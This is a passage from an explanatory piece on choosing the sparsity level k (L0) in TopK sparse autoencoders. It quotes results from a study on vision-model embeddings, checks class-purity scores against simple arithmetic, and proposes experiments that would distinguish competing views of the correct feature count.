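Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, call the choice of k in TopK SAEs arbitrary, and their results show a trade-off between purposes. They trained SAEs with 8,192 latents on image embeddings from three vision models. These are the results for the standard TopK SAE on one of the models, using the ImageNet collection of photographs:

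| k | Variance explained | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Share of a latent's images in its main class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.776 | 0.346 | 0.244 |
| 64 | 0.808 | 0.239 | 0.127 |
| 128 | 0.839 | 0.155 | 0.065 |

Someone who wants accurate reconstruction would choose 128, and someone who wants each latent to respond to one kind of image would choose 32. This seems to support the usefulness view.

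But much of the fall in the last column follows from arithmetic. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, with 50 in each class. At k = 128, the average latent fires on 50,000 × 128/8,192 ≈ 781 of them. If all latents fired equally often, at most 50/781, or 6.4 per cent, of a latent's images could belong to one class. The limits are 12.8 per cent at k = 64 and 25.6 per cent at k = 32, and all three are very close to the measured values. The score would fall this way even if the additional latents were detecting real features that many classes share, such as grass.

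Jacquier and colleagues also improved the latents without changing k. Penalising the latents that narrowly miss selection raised the similarity score at k = 64 from 0.239 to 0.309, while reconstruction stayed almost the same. A poor score at some k can therefore result from the training method, and the k with the best score may change as training methods improve.

### What would tell the views apart

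The three views lead to different expectations about experiments that researchers could run.

| | Fixed count | Variable count | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening the dictionary | Best L0 rises, then levels off | Best L0 keeps depending on width | No particular pattern |
| Tuning a threshold for each latent | Different measures agree on one L0 | Measures agree for a given dictionary | Best L0 still depends on the task |
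| Comparing independently trained SAEs | Same count on each input, once they are wide enough | Same count only for similar dictionaries | Counts can differ without either being wrong |

Disagreement between today's measures is weak evidence for the usefulness view, because imperfect SAEs can cause the measures to disagree even when a correct count exists, as happened with the scores for directions and firing on SynthSAEBench.

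For now, the variable-count view is the safest guide to training. It explains why the best L0 changes with dictionary size even in synthetic data, and it doesn't require anyone to decide whether a golden retriever is one feature or three. A sweep over both dictionary size and L0 on one layer would help show whether there is a true L0 despite this variation. If the best L0 levelled off as the dictionary grew from 16,000 latents to a million, that would support a fixed count. The researcher would also need to check for combined latents, because a growing number of them could hold L0 steady while the SAE was still finding new features.
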